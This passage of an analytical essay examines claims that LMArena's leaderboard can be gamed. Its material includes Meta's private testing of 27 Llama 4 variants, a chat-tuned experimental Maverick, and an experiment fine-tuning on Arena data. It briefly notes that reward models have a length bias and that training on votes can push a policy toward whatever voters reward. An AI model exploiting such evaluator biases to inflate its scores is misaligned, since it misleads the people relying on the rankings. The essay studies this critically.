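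The paper's best-known finding is that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. A developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score is doing best-of-n sampling over models instead of responses. Some of the winner's lead will be luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the top scorer will appear about 20 points better than it is.

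LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes how much this matters. It estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive after the release. The paper's summary reports a simulated gain of 100 points from 10 variants, while its body gives about 50 points from 20 variants. LMArena's response objects that the simulation depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on it.

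A real-world test by Singh and colleagues doesn't settle how large the effect is. They submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069. As LMArena points out, the margins of error overlap, so this difference is ordinary noise. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that is harder to explain by chance. LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps developers find the variant that people prefer. More votes would remove luck from the choice, but the winner would still be the variant that Arena voters preferred, which needn't be the best one for other users.

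LMArena also said it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. It maintained that all developers had the same right to private tests.

### The Llama 4 version that voters saw

Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The public version lacked the experimental model's expressive, emoji-filled style. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's responses were consistently longer and more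 heavily formatted. Length and formatting may have won votes by themselves, given the length bias that auditors find in reward models.

AiNews reports that the public version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when LMArena tested it. This suggests that tuning for conversation can greatly raise a model's score with LMArena's voters. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labelled the customised version as experimental and that the rules didn't expressly forbid such versions. None of these reports describes how Meta tuned that version, so the case doesn't document training against a reward model. The reports also don't compare the two versions on practical tasks.

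Choosing among 27 finished models is also a much weaker form of optimisation than training. By the best-of-n formula, it produces a KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats, measured over the developer's own list of variants. It can only pick a model that already exists, while training on voters' preferences can keep moving a policy towards whatever voters reward.

Singh and colleagues came closer to testing this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data, keeping the amount of training fixed. With 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data, the model's win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, was 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The improvement was therefore specific to Arena-style prompts, with little sign of damage elsewhere.

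LMArena objects that a language model, not people, judged ArenaHard. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but that correlation is for existing models and may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment also used supervised training on example responses, with no reward model. It therefore tests how much familiarity with the Arena's prompts and answers helps a model, and doesn't show how far rewarding a policy for votes could push it.
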